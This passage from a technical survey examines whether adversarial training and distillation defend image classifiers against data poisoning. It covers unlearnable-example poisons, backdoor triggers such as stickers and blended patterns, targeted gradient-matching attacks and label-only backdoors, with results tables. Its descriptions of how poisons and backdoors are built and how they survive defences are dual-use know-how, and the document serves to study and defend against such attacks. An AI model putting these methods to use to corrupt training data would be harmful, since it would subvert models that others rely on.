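These poisons work best when they cover nearly all the data. When Fowl and colleagues left a tenth of CIFAR-10 clean, a network trained on that tenth alone was 82.30% accurate, and adding the poisoned nine-tenths raised this to 85.34%. With half the data clean, adding the poisoned half lowered accuracy only from 92.48% to 92.20%. The poisoned images were nearly useless for training, but they did little damage to what the network learned from clean ones. An attacker who controls only a small share of the training set would therefore gain little from this kind of poison.

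### Why the original picture is within reach

Tao and colleagues' argument for adversarial training rests on the fact that distance is the same in both directions. Suppose the poisoner changes a clean picture x into x', and the distance between them is at most ε. Then x is also within ε of x'. When the trainer searches for the worst picture within ε of x', the clean original is one of the candidates, so its loss can't be higher than the maximum:

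L(x, y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x' + δ, y)

Averaging both sides over the training data gives

clean loss on the original data ≤ adversarial loss on the poisoned data

The right-hand side is what adversarial training minimises. The trainer can therefore push down the loss on clean pictures without ever seeing them.

For example, if the poisoner raises a pixel from 100 to 108, training with a budget of 8 covers every value from 100 to 116, including the original. Training with a budget of 4 covers only 104 to 112, which excludes the original.

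The bound holds for any classifier and for any poison within the budget, however the poisoner computed it. But it has several conditions:

- The labels must be correct, because adversarial training doesn't check them.
- Every poisoned example must have a clean original nearby. An example that the poisoner invented has none.
- The training budget must be at least as large as the poison's, measured in the same norm.
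- Training must actually achieve a low adversarial loss, and the result must carry over to new pictures. A bound on a high loss is true but useless.

A toy example from Tsipras and colleagues shows how adversarial training changes what a classifier learns. The data has one strong feature and thousands of weak ones that lean 0.03 towards the correct class. A poisoner who shifts the weak features by 0.06 makes them lean 0.03 towards the wrong class in the training data. An ordinary classifier learns this reversed association and misclassifies clean inputs. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.06 can move each weak feature's average anywhere between 0.09 on the wrong side and 0.03 on the correct side. This makes the weak features unreliable, so the best robust classifier uses only the strong one.

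### How much accuracy comes back

Tao and colleagues tested six poisons on CIFAR-10. They limited perturbations to 8/255 in both the poison and the adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on clean test pictures.

| Poison | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| Noise from a specially trained network | 15.76% | 82.84% |
| Towards a wrong class, separate noise for each picture | 15.70% | 84.18% |
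| Towards the correct class, separate noise for each picture | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| Towards a wrong class, one pattern per class | 9.40% | 86.37% |
| Towards the correct class, one pattern per class | 13.58% | 83.18% |
| Random, one pattern per class | 10.12% | 84.57% |

With adversarial training, every poisoned network came within about two and a half points of accuracy of the one trained on clean data. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences between these networks mean little. Adding random noise during training hardly helped, which suggests that the benefit comes from searching for the worst change to each input.

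Fowl and colleagues got a similar result with their own poison. Adversarial training raised accuracy to an average of 83.01% over five runs. The next best defence they tried, which limits each example's effect on the weights and adds noise to the updates, reached 24.61%. Blurring the pictures gave 11.94%.

The bound is also stricter than necessary. In another test, Tao and colleagues used poisons with an L2 budget of 0.5 and varied the training budget. The best training budget was about 0.4 for two of the poisons, 0.25 for two others and 0.1 for the random patterns.

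Most of the remaining loss is the drop in accuracy that adversarial training usually causes, about nine points in these tests. The drop can be much larger on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy fell from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training on clean data, and they expect poisoned data to lower it further. Later ImageNet networks have lost much less, but they were usually trained with a budget of 4/255, which is too small for the bound to cover a poison of 8/255.

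Adversarial training may not be worth the trouble for a trainer who has some data they know is clean. Fowl and colleagues trained one network normally on 5,000 clean pictures and another adversarially on 50,000 poisoned ones, and the two were about equally accurate (82.30% and 83.01%). Adversarial training is more useful when the trainer can't tell which pictures are clean.

### Noise that survives a smaller budget

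One way a poisoner can respond to adversarial training is to exceed the training budget. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) first examined why the original loss-lowering noise failed. The noise made the loss small at the poisoned picture, but the inner search of adversarial training moved to a nearby point where the loss was high again, so the network could still learn from the picture.

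They therefore chose noise that keeps the loss low even after that search. With u for the poisoner's noise and a for the trainer's perturbation, they trained a network to solve

min over θ of the average of [ min over ‖u‖ ≤ ρ_u of max over ‖a‖ ≤ ρ_a of L(x + u + a, y) ]

Fu and colleagues point out that poisoning can't defeat adversarial training if the trainer's budget ρ_a is at least as large as the poisoner's budget ρ_u. The trainer's search could then find the perturbation a = −u, which cancels the poisoner's noise u and restores the clean picture. This is Tao and colleagues' argument seen from the poisoner's side. REM works only when the poisoner has the larger budget, so it doesn't contradict their bound.

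The first version of the noise also stopped working when the trainer cropped or flipped the pictures, as most trainers do. Fu and colleagues fixed this by averaging over many random transformations, a technique attackers also use against randomised defences. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) proposed SEM, a successor that prepares the noise against random perturbations instead of adversarial ones, which takes less time.

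Zhu and colleagues compared these poisons at several training budgets. The table gives clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a poison budget of 8/255. EntF and MI-UE are newer poisons described below.

| Poison | Ordinary training | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 6/255 | Trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
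| Original unlearnable examples | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| Adversarial examples | 11.21% | 22.48% | 88.14% | 85.48% | 82.70% |
| REM | 22.94% | 30.64% | 39.45% | 81.91% | 85.99% |
| SEM | 14.78% | 19.41% | 29.77% | 86.82% | 85.99% |
| EntF | 91.96% | 81.38% | 77.95% | 76.84% | 75.72% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

Adversarial training with half the poison's perturbation budget was enough to defeat both of the older poisons. REM and SEM still worked at that level but had little or no effect when the training budget was 6/255. These two poisons force the trainer to use a larger budget and accept lower clean accuracy, but they don't make the data unusable.

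### Is adversarial training a "silver bullet"?

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* that a poison can lower a model's accuracy even when the trainer matches the poison's budget, contrary to what results had suggested by 2022. With both budgets at 8/255, their poison lowered an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 13.31 percentage points, about seven times the effect of earlier poisons. Discarding 83% of the training data, which would leave 8,500 pictures, would lower accuracy by the same amount.

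Wen and colleagues' attack, EntF, mixes up the classes in a network's internal features. The poisoner takes a reference network and finds the average features of each class, called the centroid. The "push" version of the attack moves each picture's features away from the centroid of its own class, while the "pull" version moves them towards the centroid of another class. This makes pictures from different classes hard to separate, even by the robust features that adversarial training relies on.

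The bound still holds here, but it guarantees a low clean loss only if the trainer achieves a low adversarial loss, and entangled classes make that harder.

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, EntF lowered accuracy by about nine points under adversarial training at 8/255, but by only 2.5 points under ordinary training. A trainer with a small set of clean test pictures could train both ways and keep whichever network scored better on them. But Wen and colleagues report that a hybrid poison can harm both kinds of training at once.

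Zhu and colleagues' own poison, MI-UE, does this more effectively. It makes the features of all poisoned pictures in a class almost the same, which leaves little information about the individual originals. An ordinary network trained on this data was no better than guessing. Adversarial training at 8/255 raised accuracy to 70.56%, still 14.5 points below the same training on clean data. A budget of 6/255, which had been enough to defeat REM and SEM, raised it to only 45.55%.

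MI-UE stays within the 8/255 budget, so the bound applies to that result too. Either the adversarial loss on the poisoned pictures remained high, or the network performed worse on new pictures than on the ones it had trained on. The reported accuracies are not enough to tell which.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a similar figure for another poison, 74.5% accuracy after adversarial training. It describes this as 21.5% below training on the original pictures and calls the resulting model largely unusable. But adversarial training usually lowers accuracy even without poison, so the poison probably accounts for only part of that gap.

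### Higher accuracy, less robustness

The bound covers loss only on clean pictures, so a poisoner can leave clean accuracy alone and target the robustness that adversarial training is supposed to provide. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, call this a stability attack.

In the toy example, the poisoner now shifts the weak features by 0.06 towards the correct class, so they lean 0.09 towards it. A training budget of 0.06 can only reduce this to 0.03, so the weak features still look dependable and the classifier continues to use them. It does well on clean inputs, but an attacker who shifts the weak features of a test input by 0.06 still fools it.

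On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues computed this kind of helpful noise with a slightly robust network. After adversarial training at 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.99% to 35.44%. Someone who checked only clean accuracy would think the data had improved the model. The original unlearnable examples left robust accuracy almost unchanged at 47.25%.

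A larger training budget solves the problem in principle. An attacked test picture is within ε of its clean original, and the clean original is within ε of its poisoned version, so the attacked picture is within 2ε of the poisoned one. Training with a budget of 2ε therefore covers the attacked picture. In the toy example, a budget of 0.09 is enough because it cancels the weak features completely.

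In practice, a perturbation budget of 14/255 worked well. Robust accuracy at 8/255 recovered to 48.63%, but clean accuracy fell to 80.00%. A trainer who didn't suspect poisoning would have little reason to accept that loss, and finding the right budget requires repeating a slow training process several times.

### Changes too large for the budget

A poisoner can also make changes too large for a small L-infinity budget to cover. The One-Pixel Shortcut makes the same change to a single pixel in every picture of a class, and that change can be far larger than 8/255. Hapuarachchi and Xiong adversarially trained a VGG19 network at 4/255 on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 12.20% with the One-Pixel Shortcut, 51.09% with REM, and between 72% and 86% with the other six.

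A convolution has a similar effect across the whole picture. It replaces each pixel with a weighted mix of itself and its neighbours, as a blur does. If the poisoner uses a different filter for each class, the network can learn to recognise the filter instead of the object. If a filter gives a pixel a weight of 0.8 and each of its four neighbours 0.05, a black pixel surrounded by white ones rises from 0 to 0.2, or 51/255, which is more than six times the usual budget. Smooth areas barely change, so the picture can still look natural. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe CUDA, a poison based on convolutions, as faster to make and more effective against adversarial training than earlier methods.

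The bound would still apply if the trainer chose a set of perturbations that included these changes, but the trainer would need to know roughly what the poisoner did. In 2021, Tao and colleagues gave an example using pictures that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph. Every car had a 0 above it and every truck had a 1, so an ordinary network learned only the digits. On pictures with random digits, its accuracy was 49%, about the same as guessing.

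Other researchers had tried adversarial training on the whole picture with a budget of 0.3, and accuracy with random digits was still only 52%. Tao and colleagues instead let the training attack change the digit in any way but not the photograph, and accuracy rose to 91%. They could do this because they knew which half of the picture contained the shortcut.

Some availability poisons have no suitable set of perturbations to train against, because the poisoner adds new examples or changes the labels. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number, such as when a machine will need maintenance. Their attacker adds examples with chosen inputs and answers, and keeps them close enough to genuine data to avoid notice. The existing defences they tested, which try to find bad examples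 or limit their effect, failed against this attack and sometimes made the model worse than it was with no defence. Tao and colleagues' bound doesn't help here, because an added example has no clean original and its answer may be wrong.

### Cleaning the pictures instead

Against faint noise, simple image processing can work as well as adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues tested eight poisons against a defence that includes JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and accuracy was between 81% and 83% for all eight. A second defence adds random noise to each picture, then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove both that noise and the poison. Its accuracy was between 85% and 89%. For MI-UE it was 86.18%, compared with 70.56% for adversarial training.

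Neither defence teaches the network to resist attacks when it is in use, and the second requires a suitable pretrained diffusion model. Poisoners can also adapt. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe noise that other researchers designed to survive processing such as conversion to greyscale. But Fu and colleagues note that the owner of a picture can't change the noise after releasing it, so a scraper can keep the copy and wait for a better way to clean it.

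## Does adversarial training stop backdoors and targeted poisoning?

Adversarial training can stop backdoors and targeted poisoning, but only if the training perturbations disrupt the attacker's poison or trigger. The usual faint pixel changes often fail against a small visible sticker and can strengthen the backdoor. In one CIFAR-10 test, they raised a sticker backdoor's success rate from 64.1% to 99.9%. A version that also warps the images cut the average success rate of seven backdoor attacks from 97% to 2%, but accuracy on clean images fell by about 13 percentage points.

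### Why the bound doesn't settle this case

Tao and colleagues' bound guarantees that a model with a low adversarial loss on poisoned data also has a low loss on the clean originals, provided that the poisoning is faint and the labels are correct. A backdoor attacker can break both conditions. A 3-by-3 sticker covers only 27 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, but it can change each of them by up to 255 brightness steps, while adversarial training usually allows for changes of at most 8. The attacker may also change labels, which adversarial training takes as correct.

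Even when both conditions hold, the bound limits only the average loss on clean pictures, which can be low despite either attack. A backdoored network classifies clean pictures correctly, as the attacker wants. Targeted poisoning may affect only one picture, which hardly changes an average over thousands.

The search in adversarial training can also miss a backdoor that is already forming. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that the inputs that activate a network's backdoor are not close to most ordinary pictures. A search that makes only small changes to a clean picture may never reach them.

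### Training on freshly made poisons

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, kept the structure of adversarial training but replaced the adversarial examples with poisons. In targeted poisoning, the attacker looks for altered training pictures x_p that solve

min over x_p of L(x_t, y_t, θ(x_p))

Here x_t is the target picture, y_t is the wrong label the attacker wants for it, and θ(x_p) is the set of weights after training on the altered pictures. Solving this exactly would require training a new network for every candidate poison, so attackers use shortcuts. In gradient matching, the attacker alters correctly labelled pictures so that training on them changes the weights in almost the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would.

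The defender doesn't know which picture the attacker has chosen, so the defence uses random training pictures as stand-ins:

1. Take a batch of training pictures. Randomly assign about three-quarters of them to be poisons and the rest to be targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label among the poisons.
3. Run a few steps of a poisoning attack, altering the poisons within a set budget so that they push the network towards the wrong label.
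4. Put both groups back together with their original labels and update the weights.

The network therefore practises classifying targets correctly while it learns from pictures designed to prevent that. Five attack steps per batch were enough, compared with 250 in the original gradient-matching attack, partly because the defender can attack the exact network being trained, while a real attacker has to work with a stand-in.

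Geiping and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 against several attacks. Bullseye Polytope and Poison Frogs make the network's internal representation of the poisons resemble its representation of the target, as in the earlier dog and parrot example. MetaPoison simulates several steps of the victim's training. The hidden-trigger attack uses faint changes to plant a backdoor whose patch appears only at test time. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

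| Attack | What the defender trains | No defence | Defence uses the same attack | Defence uses gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, fine-tuned | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
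| Gradient matching (variant) | Last layer only | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

Training against gradient matching also protected against the other attacks, so the defender may not need to guess the attacker's method. The percentages are rough, though, because with 20 trials a result of 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

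For the network trained from scratch against gradient matching, clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%. Training took more than four hours instead of 16 minutes.

Plots of the networks' internal features suggest how the defence works. In the defended network, the poisons no longer gathered around the target. The network assigned those that did come close to the target's true class despite their different labels, in effect treating them as labelling errors.

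### How ordinary adversarial training compares

Ordinary adversarial training can also stop targeted poisoning when the poison is faint. In the test where the defender retrained only the last layer, training with a budget of 8/255 cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 5%. But it also lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 77.8%, whereas training on poisons left it at 88.6%. The proportion of poisons in each batch mattered a lot. When Geiping and colleagues poisoned only a quarter of the pictures, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time.

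Two filters that remove suspicious training pictures did even better in this test. They stopped the attack every time, kept accuracy above 91% and took less than ten minutes, compared with about 40 minutes for training on poisons. However, the researchers gave the filters the exact number of poisoned pictures, which a defender wouldn't know. The filters were also much less effective when the network was trained from scratch.

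### An attacker who knows the defence

Geiping and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the defence. These attackers trained their own copy of the network with the same defence and settings, then computed the poisons on that copy. When the defender started from a ready-made network, the attacker had that exact network. The success rates in the table come from these stronger attacks where they were possible.

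The researchers also tried simulating the defence while computing the poisons, but this made the gradients less useful and weakened the attack. The tests were therefore adaptive, and more demanding than many in this field. However, the defence's designers ran the tests themselves, mostly reusing existing attack objectives on a better copy of the network. Such tests have missed weaknesses in other defences, so some caution is reasonable.

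### Visible triggers are harder to stop

The attacks in the table all make faint changes to the training pictures. Geiping and colleagues also tested a visible 4-by-4 trigger, either a noisy checkerboard or a Firefox logo, on 5% of CIFAR-10's training pictures. Without a defence, the backdoors worked 70% and 80% of the time.

Here, the closest equivalent to adversarial training was to search for the most damaging patch and paste it onto training pictures. This took six hours and barely helped: the backdoor still worked 63% of the time with the checkerboard trigger and 80% with the logo. Pasting on random noise lowered the checkerboard's success rate to 30%, but the logo's only to 66%. Patches cut from other training pictures gave the largest improvement with almost no loss of accuracy, but the backdoor still worked about 26% of the time with either trigger.

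### How adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that ordinary adversarial training can make a network more vulnerable to backdoors. They put a small sticker in the corner of some training pictures, using only pictures from the target class so that every label stayed correct. This attack is weak against a network trained without adversarial training, which can recognise a frog with a sticker from the frog's own features.

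Adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. The same training did work against adversarial examples, raising CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD from zero to 48.9%. A method that gives provable robustness also raised the backdoor's success rate on MNIST, from 36.3% to 92.4%.

The attacker also needed fewer poisoned images to backdoor an adversarially trained network. When Weng and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 from 5% to 1%, the backdoor worked 15.2% of the time on the ordinary network and 88.9% on the adversarially trained one. Even a single-pixel trigger worked 69.8% of the time after adversarial training.

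Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to rely on bold features instead of faint ones, and a sticker is a bold feature that always comes with the same label. Suppose a sticker has black and white squares, 255 brightness steps apart. With a budget of 8 steps, the training search can reduce the difference only to 239, so the sticker stays obvious. But the same search can wipe out many faint cues in the rest of the picture, which makes the sticker one of the most dependable clues to the label.

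This is plausible but has little direct evidence. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, called the analysis of causes "too preliminary" and objected that it relied on one example image. The NeurIPS meta-review suggested a narrower claim, that robust networks are more likely to learn triggers that agree with the class label. That fits the experiments better than a general conflict between the two kinds of robustness, because Weng and colleagues measured the effect using attacks that left labels unchanged.

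Adversarial training may make a backdoor easier to remove. Weng and colleagues used a method that reconstructs likely triggers from the finished network, then retrains the network to ignore them. On CIFAR-10, it cut the sticker's success rate from 99.9% to zero. With a more complicated trigger, the backdoor still worked 39.3% of the time on an ordinary network after retraining, but only 1.2% of the time on an adversarially trained one. These two results aren't directly comparable, because the poisoned examples had changed labels for the ordinary network and correct labels for the adversarially trained one.

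### Warping the trigger

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested several kinds of training perturbation. With the usual pixel changes, it confirmed Weng and colleagues' result. A 3-by-3 checkerboard trigger became more effective as the perturbation budget in training rose, and at 12/255 it worked every time. The success rate fell close to zero only at about 16/255, where clean accuracy was down to about 70%.

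Spatial adversarial training, which trains on the slight warps that raise the loss most instead of on changes in brightness, did much better. It lowered the checkerboard trigger's success rate from 100% to 3%, with 84.2% accuracy on clean images. Gao and colleagues suggest that warping breaks up the trigger. For instance, if a warp shifts a fine checkerboard by half a pixel, each square blends with its neighbour and turns grey. This changes the square's brightness by about 128 steps, far more than any ordinary perturbation budget allows, while the object in the image still looks much the same.

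Searching for a damaging warp also matters. Random warps that reduced accuracy by about as much left the backdoor working 45% of the time.

Spatial training left a different backdoor, triggered by a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into the whole photograph, working about 80% of the time. Ordinary pixel training at 4/255 cut the backdoor's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, even though the attacker had changed the labels. So wrong labels don't necessarily defeat adversarial training. If the search can disrupt the pattern that the mislabelled pictures share, they may become isolated errors with no rule for the network to learn.

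Since a defender rarely knows the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined the two methods. In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Find a small warp that raises the loss, and mix it with a random warp.
2. Find a small pixel change that raises the loss on the warped picture, and mix it with random noise.
3. Train on the result with the label supplied in the data.

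The random part recovers one or two points of clean accuracy. The 2022 version, which lacked the random part, reduced the success rate of each of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10 to below 6%. The average success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On the 100-class CIFAR-100, the average success rate fell from 97.9% to 5.5%, but accuracy dropped by almost 20 points, and one blended trigger still worked 23% of the time.

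In the journal version's CIFAR-10 experiments, the combined method weakened the checkerboard backdoor but did not remove it when the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the data. A trigger made of faint wavy stripes also kept a success rate above 10%.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the main CIFAR-10 results. The sticker result at 8/255 comes from Weng and colleagues, the logo and single target picture results come from Geiping and colleagues, and the rest come from Gao and colleagues.

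| Poison or trigger | Training perturbation | Success, ordinary training | Success, defended | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 sticker | Pixel changes, 8/255 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| 3-by-3 checkerboard | Pixel changes, 12/255 | 100% | 100% | about 80% |
| 3-by-3 checkerboard | Warps | 100% | 3.0% | 84.2% |
| 4-by-4 logo | Patches from other pictures | 79.7% | 25.6% | 91.2% |
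| Blended Hello Kitty | Pixel changes, 4/255 | 98.5% | 4.6% | 87.2% |
| Faint poison, one target picture | Gradient-matching poisons | 90% | 0% | 88.3% |
| Seven backdoor attacks, average | Warps and pixel changes | 97.2% | 2.4% | 81.6% |

The studies used different triggers and poisoning rates, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the studies don't contradict each other. Adversarial training failed when the perturbations left the trigger intact, and worked when they damaged the trigger more than the object. Gao and colleagues called the findings of Weng and colleagues incomplete because Weng and colleagues had not considered large perturbation budgets or other perturbations.

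Adversarial training on pixel changes can fail even when the trigger is faint. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes Grond, a backdoor whose trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three network designs, adversarial training made the networks more robust to PGD attacks but did not lower the backdoor's success rate.

The test Gao and colleagues ran with an attacker who knew the defence is also weaker than it looks. The attacker used an adversarially trained copy of the network to compute faint changes to 1% of the training pictures. Against pixel training at 8/255, the backdoor worked less than 3% of the time. But even on an undefended network, the best version worked only 48.7% of the time, and they suspected that the optimisation was too difficult. A plain checkerboard pattern had done far better against pixel training.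 They did not run this attack against warping or the combined method, so it is still unclear how well those two defences hold up against an adaptive attacker.

### SecureLearn and classifiers without gradients

Decision trees and some other classifiers have no gradient for PGD to follow. In the doctoral thesis *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, Paracha (2025) found that FGSM training helped a small neural network withstand poisoned skin-cancer data but did not work for a random forest or a support vector machine. Paracha's alternative, SecureLearn, is meant to work for both neural and non-neural classifiers.

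SecureLearn first cleans the data. It compares each example's label with those of its seven nearest neighbours, corrects labels that look wrong, and removes outliers. It then adds altered examples to the training set, a step Paracha calls feature-oriented adversarial training. The change to feature i is

0.01 × sign(f_i × x_i + 0.001)

where x_i is the feature's value and f_i is a score for how important it is to the classifier. This isn't a search for the worst change. If the scores and values are never negative, as with ordinary pixel brightnesses, the sign is always positive and the formula simply adds 0.01 to every feature.

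Paracha tested random forests, decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and small neural networks on two sets of handwritten digits and a set of flower measurements. With 20% of the data poisoned, the feature-oriented step cut the neural network's false discovery rate (the share of its positive predictions that are wrong) from 0.18 to 0.01 on one digit set. For a random forest on MNIST, the rate fell only from 0.21 to 0.16.

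The tests of SecureLearn are much too narrow to show that it is "attack-agnostic", as the thesis calls it. All three attacks gave examples wrong labels, and none planted a trigger. The attacker knew the dataset and the type of classifier, but Paracha describes no attack designed around SecureLearn, so the tests were not adaptive. An obvious adaptive attack would place mislabelled examples close together, so that their nearest neighbours confirm the wrong label.

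### What the defender has to know in advance

A backdoor or a targeted attack hardly affects clean accuracy, so the defender has to choose the training perturbations without being able to measure whether they work against the real trigger.

That choice depends on whether the trigger is a local patch or covers the whole picture, how large a change it makes, and how much of the data is poisoned. For example, spatial training with a fairly large warp stopped most checkerboard attacks with changed labels, but not when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data. A defender could plant several kinds of test trigger and measure the results, but these would not show how well the defence works against other kinds.

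An attacker may also use more than one trigger. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) planted seven backdoors in one CIFAR-10 network, with triggers including a patch, a single pixel, blended patterns and wavy stripes. The network learned all seven with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Six existing defences failed to give useful protection, and even the best left three of the backdoors working almost every time.

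Alex and colleagues did not test adversarial training. Gao and colleagues' combined method is the most promising version for this situation because it doesn't assume one type of trigger, but they tested it against only one backdoor at a time. Wavy stripes, the trigger it defended against least well, were also among the seven triggers in Alex and colleagues' test.

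## What does distillation do to a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model?

Defensive distillation probably passes most poisoning on to the second network, because that network trains on the same poisoned pictures, with labels from a first network that has already learned the poison. Other forms of distillation can weaken a backdoor, but only if the defender has something clean to distil from. In one set of tests, Neural Attention Distillation cut the average success rate of six backdoors from 99% to 7%, using clean pictures equal to 5% of the training data. Attackers have since built backdoors that survive distillation, including some that appear only in the distilled network.

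### Defensive distillation on poisoned data

Take the earlier backdoor in which stop signs with stickers carry the label "speed limit". Defensive distillation would pass it on like this:

1. The first network trains on the pictures and learns that a sticker means "speed limit".
2. The defender runs the training pictures through this network. A clean stop sign gets a soft label that is mostly "stop", and a stop sign with a sticker gets one that is mostly "speed limit".
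3. The second network trains on the same pictures with the soft labels, so it also sees stickers paired with "speed limit".
4. The defender sets the temperature back to 1, which doesn't change the network's answers.

No step in the procedure that Papernot and McDaniel describe checks labels against a trusted source. The second network minimizes its loss by matching the first network's outputs, including on pictures with stickers. The high temperature hardly softens the attacker's label, because the first network learns larger logits that offset the temperature.

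Distillation is no more promising against poisons with correct labels. A network trained on pictures with faint class-wide patterns classifies nearly all of them correctly, so its soft labels would be close to the original ones, and the patterns would still be in the pictures. In targeted poisoning with correct labels, there are no wrong labels for relabelling to fix. The poison would have to work on a second network with different starting weights, but attackers usually have to plan for that anyway.

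Scattered labelling errors are the most likely exception. If an attacker relabels random pictures of frogs as trucks, the first network may still rate them as mostly "frog", and its soft labels would then repair some of the damage. This would fail if the first network had memorised the wrong labels.

Direct tests of these predictions are hard to find. Badjie, Cecílio and Casimiro (2023) come closest in *Denoising Autoencoder-based Defensive Distillation as an Adversarial Robustness Algorithm*. They state that defensive distillation "remains susceptible to data poisoning attacks" and add a filter that tries to restore altered training images and discards those it can't restore. They poisoned a set of German traffic sign images with FGSM and a multi-step version of it, then distilled at a temperature of 5. The final network classified 76.09% of adversarial test inputs correctly.

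That figure measures resistance to altered inputs when the model is in use, which is a different threat from poisoned training data. Badjie and colleagues also don't report results for a distilled network trained without the filter, so their experiment doesn't show how much harm the poison did or how much the filter helped.

### What a student needs to learn a backdoor

Better evidence comes from experiments that poison only the teacher or only the pictures. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 teacher with a backdoor that worked 99.9% of the time, then distilled it into a student using clean pictures. The backdoor worked on the student only 0.20% of the time. The clean pictures didn't contain the trigger, so the student had little chance to learn the teacher's response to it.

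Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, used a clean teacher and poisoned the student's training data by adding a small white square to pictures of deer and labelling them "frog". A student that learned only from these hard labels learned the backdoor almost perfectly. For a student that learned only from the teacher's soft labels, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero, because the teacher still classified the marked pictures as deer.

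An ordinary backdoor therefore seems to need both the trigger in the pictures and the attacker's class in the labels, and defensive distillation on a poisoned dataset supplies both.

But a clean teacher doesn't fully protect the student. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues used PGD to alter the deer pictures until the clean teacher classified them as frogs, and then added the white square. The teacher's soft labels therefore matched the attacker's labels. The student learned the backdoor, and the square alone made it classify ordinary deer as frogs 99% of the time. In that test the attacker had replaced all the deer pictures with poisoned versions, but the attack still worked about 75% of the time when only a tenth were replaced.

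The backdoor's success rate depended heavily on the method used to alter the pictures. It was at most 13% with Carlini and Wagner's attack instead of PGD. Ma and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers were less stable on those pictures, or that the student learned to recognise the alteration instead of the square. They tested only one pair of classes on CIFAR-10, deer and frogs.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the training labels. Jha and colleagues trained a backdoored network and saved copies of its weights during training. They then searched for labels that would make a training step on clean pictures change the weights in nearly the same way as a step on poisoned pictures. After they changed 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels, a trigger of faint wavy stripes worked 99.4% of the time, but a trigger of three altered pixels worked only 21.2% of the time.

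A version of the attack that uses soft labels was even stronger, which is a danger for anyone who takes soft labels from an untrusted source. In defensive distillation, the defender produces the soft labels, so an attacker would have to influence them through the first network's training data.

### Neural Attention Distillation

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, start with a network that already has a backdoor and try to remove it. The defender needs a small set of clean, correctly labelled pictures:

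1. Copy the backdoored network and fine-tune the copy on the clean pictures. The copy becomes the teacher.
2. Keep the original backdoored network as the student.
3. Run the clean pictures through both networks and compare which parts of each picture they respond to.
4. Adjust the student's weights so that it classifies the pictures correctly and responds to the same parts as the teacher. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

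The comparison uses attention maps. A layer in an image network produces many grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each position in the picture. To make an attention map, the defender squares the numbers and adds them up across channels at each position. If A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's maps at layer l, the distance between them is

D_l = ‖ A_T / ‖A_T‖₂ − A_S / ‖A_S‖₂ ‖₂

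Each map is divided by its own L2 norm, so the distance between maps depends only on the pattern of attention. For example, suppose a map has two positions, with values of 4 and 3 for the teacher and 3 and 4 for the student. The scaled maps are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the distance between them is 0.28. Doubling both of the student's values would not change the distance.

The student minimises the average over the clean pictures of

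L(x, y) + β × Σ_l D_l

where L is the ordinary classification loss and the sum covers three depths in the network. A larger β removes more of the backdoor but can lower accuracy.

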